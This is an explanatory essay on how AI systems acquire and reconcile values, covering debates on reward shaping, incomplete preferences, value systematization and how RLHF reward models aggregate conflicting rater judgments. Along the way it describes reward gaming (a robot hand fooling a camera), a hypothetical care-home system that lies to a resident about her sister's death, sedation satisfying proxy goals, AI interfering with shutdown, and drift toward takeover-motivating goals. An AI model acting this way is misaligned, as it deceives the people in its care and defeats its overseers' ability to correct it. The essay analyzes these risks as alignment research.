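Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the training would not produce a general intelligence. He argued that an AI that only learned to approach diamonds would remain a stupid robot, and that if the developers gave it tasks that required thought, the rewards would also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his tasks do require thought, and that it would be fine for the AI to care about understanding the world as well. He also suggested that reinforcement learning could improve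 on imitation by rearranging skills the model already had, just as simple statistical rules often beat human experts because the experts know which facts matter but weigh them badly. He admitted that his training would need a lot of data. Developers have since built very capable systems in roughly this way, by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, so Soares's objection looks weaker than it did in 2022.

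Soares also expected the AI to pick up goals that correlated with diamonds in training, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond. Turner agreed that this was one of the main ways his story could fail. But he asked why these goals would replace the diamond drive rather than exist alongside it, and he thought fairly simple changes to the training could deal with the problem.

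The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a more detailed version of this objection. The people who give the rewards will make mistakes, some of which will follow a pattern. A drive that fits the pattern earns reward in every case where the diamond drive does, and also in the cases people get wrong, so training strengthens it more. Turner replied that the AI would have a concept of diamonds long before it had any concept of how people hand out rewards. Wentworth answered that it wouldn't need to understand the whole procedure. In an earlier experiment, a robot hand learned to hover between a ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

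Turner then asked what would go wrong if he rewarded the AI 99% of the time for approaching cut diamonds and 90% of the time for approaching uncut ones. He suggested that it might just like cut ones a little more. Wentworth agreed that failing to reward something good is usually not very dangerous, but said the danger comes from rewarding something bad, such as approaching a convincing fake. In the care home, likewise, little harm follows if the son sometimes forgets to give a good rating after a pleasant evening. But if he gives one whenever he gets a photograph of his mother smiling, the system may learn to produce such photographs.

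Soares's remaining objection is the most relevant to conflict. He argued that even if the diamond drive forms, what it turns into will depend heavily on how the AI resolves its internal conflicts. Most people could not kill 100,000 others one at a time, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this might decide to care more about distant people, or to dismiss their reluctance to kill people close by as squeamishness. Similarly, a person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel a faint unease about it. After thinking it over, they may still side with the unease, even though the enjoyment is stronger now.

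Turner replied that an AI which chooses mainly by counting diamonds would not adopt new values that produced no diamonds. He considered this a strong argument, though he wanted a mathematical theory of how coalitions of values behave. He also thought the mockery example was less mysterious than Soares suggested, because a drive is likely to lose when it directly opposes several stronger drives that are all active during reflection.

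Turner's answer depends on the diamond drive being active and dominant when the AI reflects, but the AI learned that drive in mazes. A commenter suggested that the drives most closely tied to planning, such as drives for power or knowledge, would have an advantage because they would already be active when reflection began. The commenter compared the others to an urge to eat ice cream, which a person plans around without thinking it morally important. Another commenter proposed training the AI while it reflected and rewarding it for concluding in favor of diamonds. That might work, but by then the AI could understand what the developers were doing, and Turner's reason for trusting the early training would no longer apply.

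### Drives and scores

If every drive the AI learns is slightly wrong, a powerful agent might find and exploit the errors, or it might have no reason to look for them.

Turner thinks it would have no reason. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If the boy cares about getting good evaluations from her, he benefits from anything that inflates them, and he will find more such tricks as he gets cleverer. If he instead cares about working hard, he gains nothing by fooling his mother or himself. His liking for work is part of how he decides what to do, including what to think about next, rather than a score he tries to raise.

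The diamond AI might have a flaw that makes it absurdly enthusiastic about growing bacteria in diamond-shaped colonies on the third Tuesday of the year. If it knew about the flaw, it could predict that dwelling on such plans would lead it to choose one, which would produce no diamonds, so it would think about something else. Turner also describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this, he can avoid the house.

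Errors would still occur, because whoever picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one that looks better than it is. Economists and decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Turner considers the everyday amount of it survivable, as when a researcher chooses a slightly worse project because they were grumpy while considering a good one.

Wentworth doubted that having many drives would help much. If all of them are imperfect, the conditions that make one fail will probably make others fail too, so some actions are likely to exploit all of them at once. He also expected training to increase the weight of the best-fitting drives exponentially, so that a few drives built on people's mistakes could come to dominate. He saw no sharp difference between Turner's agent and one that maximizes a score, because a mind that searches piecemeal, guided by many drives, may be indirectly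 maximizing an approximate score.

Turner answered that the more drives influence the outcome, the more likely it is that one of them is the right one. That depends on how much the drives differ. Suppose the care-home system has drives toward calm faces, quiet nights and few complaints. Heavy sedation satisfies all three, and adding a drive toward a steady pulse would not change that. Adding one drive toward time spent walking outdoors would help more than adding ten that sedation also satisfies.

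Turner is right that an agent need not look for flaws in its own drives. But, as with Byrnes's plan, this doesn't help if the drive was wrong from the start. The system that likes calm faces would not see sedation as a trick. The rough program at the end of Turner's essay also weakens his contrast. It starts with an empty plan and accepts each change that leads to more predicted diamonds, so the diamond drive does supply a score, which the agent raises step by step. Theorems about strongly optimizing imperfect proxies apply to such an agent to the extent that it raises the score far.

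### Circles and gaps

Turner's AI ended up with a single utility function because conflicts among its drives left it with fewer diamonds. Other agents with conflicting drives may not have a reason to merge them. That depends on whether the conflict makes their preferences cyclic, so that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or incomplete, so that they don't rank some options against each other.

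A system with *cyclic preferences* might prefer an evening in the lounge to one in the garden, the garden to a film, and the film to the lounge. If it would pay a little for each change, someone could use a money pump, charging it for three changes that return it to the evening it started with. The system's own preferences force it into this loss because it strictly prefers every step.

Incomplete preferences have gaps instead, like the son's when he had to choose between three more years for his mother behind a locked door and two with the garden. Call the locked-door years A, the same years with a slightly nicer room A+, and the garden years B. The *small-improvement argument* uses this pattern to show that he is not simply indifferent:

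- He prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
- He prefers A+ to A.
- He does not prefer A+ to B.

If he thought A and B were exactly equal, he would have to think that A+, which is better than A, is also better than B. He doesn't, so he can't think A and B are equal, and he has no ranking of them.

Ronald de Sousa first presented the argument in 1974, and the philosopher Ruth Chang made it well known with an example about choosing a career. Someone who can't decide whether to be a corporate lawyer or a philosopher will usually still be undecided if the law firm offers another $1,000.

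The argument assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning here that if A+ is better than A, and A is equal to B, then A+ is better than B. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that the argument can be reversed. Someone who starts by assuming completeness, meaning that all options can be ranked, equality included, must conclude that A and B are equal and that transitivity fails. A defender of both assumptions can say instead that the son is merely uncertain which life is better, and that a fully rational person would see it that way. The argument therefore shows that people with such preferences can't satisfy both transitivity and completeness. It doesn't itself give a reason to give up completeness, although many people find a gap in the ranking the most natural description of what the son feels.

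A gap in his preferences can still leave him worse off. Suppose the home has offered his mother A+. It then offers B instead, and he may accept because he ranks neither above the other. Next it offers A in place of B, and he may accept again. If he accepts both offers, he ends up with A when he could have kept A+. Unlike the system with circular preferences, he never had to trade, but his preferences didn't rule out either trade.

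### Two people and one pizza

He could avoid that loss by refusing every trade between unranked options. Wentworth once thought this made gaps harmless, until Soares persuaded him that refusing has a downside too. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate the downside with a pizza they share. They accept a new topping only if both prefer it. John values pepperoni at 3, mushroom at 2 and anchovy at 1. David values anchovy at 3, pepperoni at 2 and mushroom at 1. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others.

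Some invented odds show what this costs. Say they have a mushroom pizza half the time and an anchovy pizza half the time, and they get a single offer: anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. John would veto anchovy and David would veto pepperoni. Before they know which pizza they have, their expected values are these:

| Offers they agree to accept | David | John |
|---|---|---|
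| Neither | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Only anchovy in place of mushroom | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Only pepperoni in place of anchovy | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both men gain if they promise in advance not to use their vetoes. This replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged.

If they had anchovy 80% of the time, giving up his veto completely would lower David's expected value from 2.6 to 2.2. But he could promise to give way with a probability of one in four. They would then still have anchovy 80% of the time and pepperoni the other 20%, and each would gain 0.2. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a random contract is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. They conclude that these preferences are unstable, because a system that has them can gain by committing itself to more complete preferences, and can keep gaining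 until it acts on a single utility function.

The care-home system's safety and freedom drives could be in the same position as the two diners. If either drive could veto any change to the resident's evening, the system would miss arrangements that were better for both drives over a month. A bargain, such as opening the door on dry evenings and keeping it shut on icy ones, could fix this. The system would then have a definite ranking of arrangements that still reflected both drives.

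Wentworth and Lorell offer the argument as a sketch and list several weak points. The diners ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. If they could later trade a mushroom pizza for a sausage one, which both like best, mushroom would be worth more to them than its taste alone would suggest. If they disagreed about which offers were coming, they might not find probabilities that suited them both, though they could perhaps bet with each other instead.

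They wrote it partly in response to Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using gaps for safety. Thornley argued that an AI with no preference about when people shut it down would have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. If gaps tend to close, that protection might not last.

### Choosing without a full ranking

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that an agent can leave its preferences incomplete and still avoid the bad trades. He adapted a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* by Bradley (2015), who holds that rationality does not require complete preferences. Bradley's rule eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another, and then every option the agent considers exactly equal to an eliminated one. Petersen applies the rule to whole plans and adds a kind of memory. Among the plans acceptable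 now, the agent must not pick one that was strictly worse than an alternative available earlier.

Under this rule, the son may trade the nicer room (A+) for the garden (B). He may not then trade the garden for the ordinary room (A), because he would end up worse off than if he had kept the nicer room.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if they never even permit one. His results need some conditions:

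- The preferences contain no circle with a strict preference in it. Bradley shows that this requirement, which is weaker than transitivity, is enough for his rule always to leave at least one option.
- To be opportunistic, the agent must look ahead at the choices to come. An agent that thinks only about the present choice can still be unexploitable, as long as it knows what each option leads to.
- Under uncertainty, the agent has definite probabilities for what might happen. If it simply makes a fresh plan at every step, these probabilities must not depend on what it plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from the end of the decision problem can do without that restriction.

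This rule changes the result in the pizza example if we treat the two diners as one agent that prefers a plan when both their expected values are higher. If the agent looks ahead, it compares the plans in the table and rules out accepting neither offer, since accepting both is better for each man. It therefore gets the gain from the contract without ranking anchovy against pepperoni. The other three plans remain acceptable. The loss that Wentworth and Lorell found therefore came from combining gaps with shortsighted vetoes, and an agent that plans ahead can avoid it.

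Wentworth objected that an agent following Petersen's rule picks one acceptable plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences, so the gaps in its preferences close immediately. Petersen replied that an agent can choose an option without preferring it. An agent that picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ the next time. A mule that can't rank hay against water becomes predictable once it starts walking toward the hay, but it has not come to prefer hay. Petersen also proved that, when agents meet options they had never thought of, the number of options they can't rank against one another limits how far the gaps can close, however many choices they face.

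Petersen wants to know whether the agent would mind having the other option, and his theorems answer that well. Wentworth wants to know what the agent does, which matters more to someone standing at a locked door. The rule permits the care-home system to open the door or to keep it shut, so something else has to determine which it does, perhaps just the order in which the plans came up. Unlike an arbitrary ranking, though, a gap shows the makers where the system has no basis for a choice, and they could have it ask the resident.

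Gaps also cause trouble when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the son has to choose between two homes before a coin toss decides which one will offer his mother the garden years and which the locked-door years. The north home has slightly nicer rooms however the coin lands. Since both homes have the same chance of offering each kind of life, it seems he must prefer the one with nicer rooms. Yet once the coin has landed, he will be comparing garden years with locked-door years, and a nicer room doesn't settle that comparison, so perhaps he may choose either home. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that he must prefer the north home. Petersen represents an agent with gaps by a set of utility functions, and the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. Every function ranks the north home higher here, so the son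 must prefer it in Petersen's framework too, but Petersen assumes this rather than deriving it.

### When reflection simplifies

A bargain between drives gives each some weight, but reflection might also end a conflict by treating one value as a case of another. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) describes how an agent can come to represent its old values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. For example, a nurse who objects to locked doors, lies about a diagnosis and sedating people for the staff's convenience might conclude that her objection had always been to taking decisions away from residents. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for an AGI to acquire misaligned goals broad enough to motivate it to take over.

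It isn't obvious why an agent would do this. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one side argued that someone with two moral rules has no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and that a capable mind will notice and repair such faults in its thinking. A commenter asked why the mind wouldn't act on whichever rule felt stronger at the time, as people do constantly. Another suggested that these gut decisions could become part of what the two rules mean, so that values grew more systematic without anyone reasoning about them.

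People don't seem to systematize their values completely. One commenter suspected that in many self-described hardcore utilitarians, who say they care only about total welfare, the verbal part of the mind is somewhat confused, argues with the rest, and sometimes suppresses it. The same commenter thought it undesirable to systematize human values completely or to preserve them all exactly as they are.

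Some simplification would be welcome in the care home. Suppose the system has learned to care about the residents' comfort, company and safety, and has also picked up the nurses' slight preference for residents who are quiet and say thank you. If it comes to see comfort, company and safety as parts of looking after people, that preference won't fit, and the system may drop it, as the nurses would probably want.

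But suppose the system decides that everything it values is a way of keeping residents content. It then tells the truth only when the truth is comforting. A resident asks why her sister, who died in March, hasn't visited, and the system says the sister is traveling, without any conflict between its values. A nurse who told the same lie would feel uneasy, and that would give her a reason to reconsider what the resident would want to know. Reflection has removed the system's conflict by discarding a value that still mattered.

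The difference is whether the people concerned would disown what the system drops, and a principle's simplicity is not a reliable sign of that. "Keep the home calm" is simpler than anything the system's makers had in mind, and it accounts for much of what they rewarded, because calm residents seldom fall and their relatives seldom complain. A system that organized its values around calm would turn the preference for quiet residents into its main principle and treat a resident who wanted to walk in the garden after supper as a disturbance.

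## What a single reward score keeps of conflicting judgments

A system that has learned several drives may lose some of them when it reflects, but a conflict between values can also disappear much earlier, when developers combine people's judgments into a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, a reward model provides this signal by giving each answer one score. Much of the complexity of the raters' values can survive this step, because a reward model is a large neural network whose score can depend on many features of an answer. Conflict is harder to preserve, because an answer gets only one score even when raters disagree about it.

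### Fitting scores to choices

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

Probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

This is the logistic function of A's lead. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

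Developers fit the model by looking for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. For each comparison, training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the change is larger when the model had given the winner a lower chance of being chosen. The change is nine times as large for a winner given a 10% chance as for one given 90%.

The formula treats contradictions between raters as random error around one set of true scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes the raters interchangeable. When raters really disagree, fitting the scores becomes a way of combining their votes, which the paper analyzes using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

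### A conflict that cancels out

Suppose the care home's makers ask raters to rank three ways for the resident to spend the time after supper: walking in the garden alone (A), walking there with a nurse (B), or sitting in the lounge (C). A third of the raters care most about her freedom and rank the options A, B, C. Another third care most about her safety and rank them B, C, A. The rest are night staff, who rank them C, A, B. They would like her to stay in the lounge, but if she does go out, they would rather she went alone, because an escort leaves too few nurses for everyone else.

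A group of raters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one, even when every rater is consistent. No set of scores can represent this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that when there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority vote exactly when the votes contain no cycle.

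Here the best fit gives all three options the same score. Each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, which averages to the half that equal scores predict. The scores would have been the same if every rater had tossed a coin. Training on them doesn't favor any of the three options, so what the system does after supper still depends on the habits it had before.

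A small advantage in score, perhaps from a slightly warmer description of the lounge, could also decide which answer the model favors. In the idealized version of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is its score and β measures how strongly training favors higher scores. If β is 100, an answer that scores 0.05 above its rival becomes about 150 times as likely, relative to that rival, as it was before training.

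The tie also depends on the makers asking about all three pairs equally often. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a cycle like this to show that the RLHF solution depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. If nobody compared A with C, the fit would put A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It would then predict that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when two thirds prefer C.

Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three options produce a cycle. They also prove that as the number of options grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast, even with only three raters. But the proof assumes that people rank the options at random, with at most a bounded tilt toward the better ones. Real raters mostly agree that a polite, correct answer is better than gibberish, so the result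 probably overstates how common cycles are. A cycle among mediocre answers also does no harm if another answer beats all of them.

### A majority that loses

If we leave out the night staff, and 60% of the raters rank the options A, B, C while 40% rank them B, C, A, the walk alone (A) beats both the escorted walk (B) and the lounge (C) by 60 to 40. Social choice theorists call it a Condorcet winner because it wins all its majority votes. The fitted scores still put the escorted walk first.

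This happens because training raises an option's score when the option wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it when the option wins less often, until each option's predicted total wins against all its rivals match its actual total. An option with more total wins must then have a higher score. With evenly sampled pairs, the totals are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 for B, and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. The scores that reproduce these totals are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

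| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first option | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Walk alone or escorted walk | 60% | 42% |
| Walk alone or lounge | 60% | 78% |
| Escorted walk or lounge | 100% | 82% |

The totals are correct, but the prediction for the first pair is on the wrong side of 50% because the comparisons included the lounge. If the makers had asked only about the two walks, the walk alone would have scored higher. The escorted walk scores higher instead because everyone prefers it to the lounge, an option that nobody ranks first.

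Ranking options by total wins is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues trace the link between the Borda count and this kind of fitting to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example, in which three of five people like blue best but red gets the most wins, and calls the result counterintuitive.

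In the care home, though, the result looks rather good, because an escorted walk is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of raters rank an unescorted walk last. The Borda count tends to favor such compromises over options that people either love or hate, but it can also favor bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that chatbots may feel like "the safe average" partly because of this arithmetic, not only because developers trained them to be cautious.

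The ranking also depends on the number of near-duplicate answers, which is harder to defend. Suppose the training data contain four wordings of the walk alone, and raters split evenly between any two of them. Each wording then gets 2.7 wins and the escorted walk gets 2.6, so the walk alone moves back into first place although no rater has changed their mind. This could easily happen, because language models produce many paraphrases of their favorite answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone has to define how similar two answers must be to count as close.

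Developers often avoid the Borda count, perhaps without meaning to, by taking a majority vote on each pair and discarding the split. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fit then ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, and that the same is true when each pair has only one label. The paper suggests that this explains why RLHF works well despite failing many tests from voting theory. In the example, majority labels would put the walk alone first and remove any sign that 40% of the raters thought it the worst option.

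The single-label result is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is one person. If a different rater judged each pair, the walk alone would win both its comparisons only 36% of the time. A reward model also has to generalize, so single labels on thousands of similar evenings may have the same effect as many votes on one evening. Total wins would then matter again.

Real reward models generalize by computing all their scores from shared parameters, which causes a further problem. In the idealized fit, where each option has its own score, an option that everyone prefers to another always scores higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The weights that best fit the comparisons as a whole sometimes rank one answer above another even though every rater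 prefers the second.

### Hidden differences between raters

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that the Borda result covers much more than open disagreement. *Hidden context* is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They proved that standard fitting combines hidden contexts by Borda count.

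Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on getting into college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users are well off and each loses 1 point from seeing the information, while each of the others gains 20. Including it would benefit the average user by 3.2 points, but users would vote against it 80 to 20. The Borda count uses only an option's position in each person's ranking, so it gives too little weight to people with much at stake. They add that giving extreme preferences their full weight could also be dangerous. Raters who understand the system also have an incentive to exaggerate, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

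The team tested this by training reward models on comparisons Anthropic had collected, in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The team then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. One trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, and one trained on both kinds of comparison preferred it 25.1% of the time. The combined model's score did not keep harmlessness separate from helpfulness, so a very helpful answer could score well despite being harmful.

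Hidden context can also distort a reward model when raters write their own questions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and prefer technical answers. A reward model trained without information about who is asking may learn to score technical answers higher on those topics, even when a layperson is asking, such as a patient's worried son.

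Comparisons also carry little information about how strongly people feel. An even split could mean that nobody cares, or that two halves of the population care intensely and want opposite things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average satisfaction can be lost because this information is missing. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average the method achieves. Suppose people choose something they value at 1 over something they value at 0 about 99.3% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, every possible method has a distortion of at least about 2.5, so in some populations it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average satisfaction.

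In the worst case, RLHF can do far worse than that unavoidable minimum. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original, and under that restriction RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially as people's choices become more reliable. A reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, found that RLHF can be nearly as good on average as the best possible method if the answers that raters compare come from the same distribution as the model's own answers before RLHF. When the two distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless they differ a great deal. Developers have some control over how much they differ, so disagreement among people alone seems unlikely to ruin the average result, although a minority can still be served badly.

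### Ratings without a preference behind them

All these results assume that raters have preferences to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often don't. Their argument draws on an old survey finding that people asked the same political question months apart often give almost unrelated answers.

The researchers looked for similar inconsistencies in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which record people's ratings on 100-point scales. They used a program to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% were. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear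 reactor's safety controls a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

The team then examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM. They judged that in 25 the rater had no real preference, and that in 14 the rater had apparently made up a preference on the spot, depending on what came to mind. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Inconsistent ratings of greetings matter less for alignment than cases like this, since a random opinion about "hello" contains no information about values but probably does little damage.

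The less consistent raters also leaned toward lower harm scores, which random error around a shared opinion would not explain. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

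The remaining raters were not necessarily right. Someone who calls everything extremely harmful will look very consistent, which could explain part of the pattern. The comparison of differently worded prompts also used only seven pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models. But their evidence does show that the verdict on many prompts depends on which raters are counted, a choice developers may not realize they are making.

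Some unstable answers may come from gaps in people's preferences. The son who couldn't rank the locked-door years against the garden years would still have to tick one box, and might tick the other next week. The reward model would learn from many such answers that the two lives are about equally good. A slightly nicer room would then be enough to tip the system toward the locked door, although it wouldn't settle the choice for the son.

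### Keeping the disagreement

One way to preserve conflict is to replace the single score with a range. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer, which is wide when hidden context makes a large difference. They could then judge an answer by the low end of its range. In one version, this reduced how often the model preferred harmful answers to jailbreak prompts from 32.1% to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness didn't change, but was about two percentage points below the standard model's. A range shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who disagrees or why, and judging every answer by its worst scores gives a great deal of power to whoever objects.

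Adding dimensions can help a reward model predict what people choose. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four measurements to the text of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request, and how closely it matched the question. The best result rose from under 0.74 to 0.84 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But their model still combines everything into one score. To keep a conflict between safety and freedom, developers would have to leave the dimensions separate, and they could only include those they had thought of.

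*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead fits several complete reward functions and weights them so that together they reproduce the observed split on each pair. In the second care-home example, two functions weighted 60% and 40% would do this perfectly. Three equally weighted functions would reproduce the cycle. Nobody has to sort raters into groups beforehand, but different sets of functions can match the same splits, so a function may not correspond to any real group of people. The system also needs a rule for choosing between the functions when it acts.

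Other models allow cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each answer by several numbers instead of one and computes a separate result for each pair, so it can represent three answers that each beat the next, as in rock, paper, scissors. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that forms cycles. These models describe the raters more accurately, but a cycle has no best answer for the system to aim at.

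Nash learning from human feedback deals with this by treating the choice as a game between two versions of the system, in which each wins by giving the answer that more raters prefer. In the cycle, it picks each option a third of the time. This method achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues. Liu and colleagues present it as a way to preserve minority preferences, but they prove that it mixes answers only if there is no Condorcet winner. In the second example, it would choose the walk alone every evening. The 40% who rank that option last would do better under the ordinary Borda-like score, which chooses the escort.

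Developers could also first list the properties they want, then look for a voting rule that has them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violates unanimous preferences and majority rankings less often than standard fitting does, and handles cycles and missing comparisons. So far it works only for scores that are weighted sums of features, and making it efficient for large numbers of answers remains an open problem. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method that aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size. The tradeoff is that, when the majority has a consistent ranking, the method is guaranteed to match it only in the limit of an infinitely large setting.

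Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is roughly that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and rank any two options without regard to the others. The Borda count fails the last condition, which is why the lounge's place in the rankings determined which of the two walks scored higher.

### The case for averaging

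Much disagreement is error, as when a tired nurse clicks the wrong box or a relative misreads the question. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind for every option, the fitted scores rank the options by their true average value. Preserving the noise would only make the system less reliable.

Averaging can also remove a prejudice that only a few raters share. The relatives who mark down any outing that would reduce an inheritance have little effect on the score if most relatives don't. A set of reward functions that reproduced everyone's judgments might include one for those relatives, and a system that sometimes acted on it would then protect the inheritance. Averaging does not remove a prejudice that most raters share, such as the nurses' preference for quiet residents. Strong training can make the effect of that prejudice worse,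 because it turns a small lead in score into a large difference in behavior.

The system also has to leave the door either open or locked after supper, and even a careful record of the disagreement doesn't determine which. Any of these methods must eventually settle the conflict by a vote, a random choice, a minimum standard or somebody's decision. A simple average at least produces a definite answer that people can inspect and complain about.

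These points are reasons to settle a conflict at some stage, but not necessarily while fitting the reward model. A system that kept information about the conflict could respond to it. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might show several answers, draft a statement that most people could accept, or follow the view that a particular user says they hold. The care-home system could ask the resident, who gave none of the ratings. To know when to ask, it would have to distinguish a real conflict from a question that nobody cares about, and both can produce equal scores. It would also have to ask rarely enough that the staff didn't switch the feature off. No method of counting votes can determine which concerns should count, so someone would still have to decide to count the nurses' fear of another fall but not the relatives' concern for their inheritance.

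## What trained models have been found to inherit

Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. They change the model to output a score instead of the next word, then train it on raters' comparisons. Any leanings the language model had could remain in the scores. The arithmetic of combining votes doesn't account for these leanings because it treats everything the reward model learns as coming from its raters.

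### Freedom or love

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such leanings in ten leading open reward models. They had each model score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and each model has a fixed list of them, about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in Google's Gemma. One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same comparisons, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave its highest to variations of "Freedom".

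A result from one question could be due to chance, so Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the exercise with 54 variations of the question and with lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. The *agency* words concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and the *communion* words concern relationships ("love", "friends"). For each model and question, the team ranked the words by score and took the median rank for each theme. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. With two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

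Half of the questions asked for the worst thing ever, and for those the pattern reversed. A model that gave high scores to agency words regardless of the question would have ranked them high in both cases. When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Of these differences, only the one for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed in the same direction, so they probably reflect vocabulary more than values.

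In both groups, the ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, more communion words, which concern relationships, than agency words, which concern things like freedom and opportunity. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

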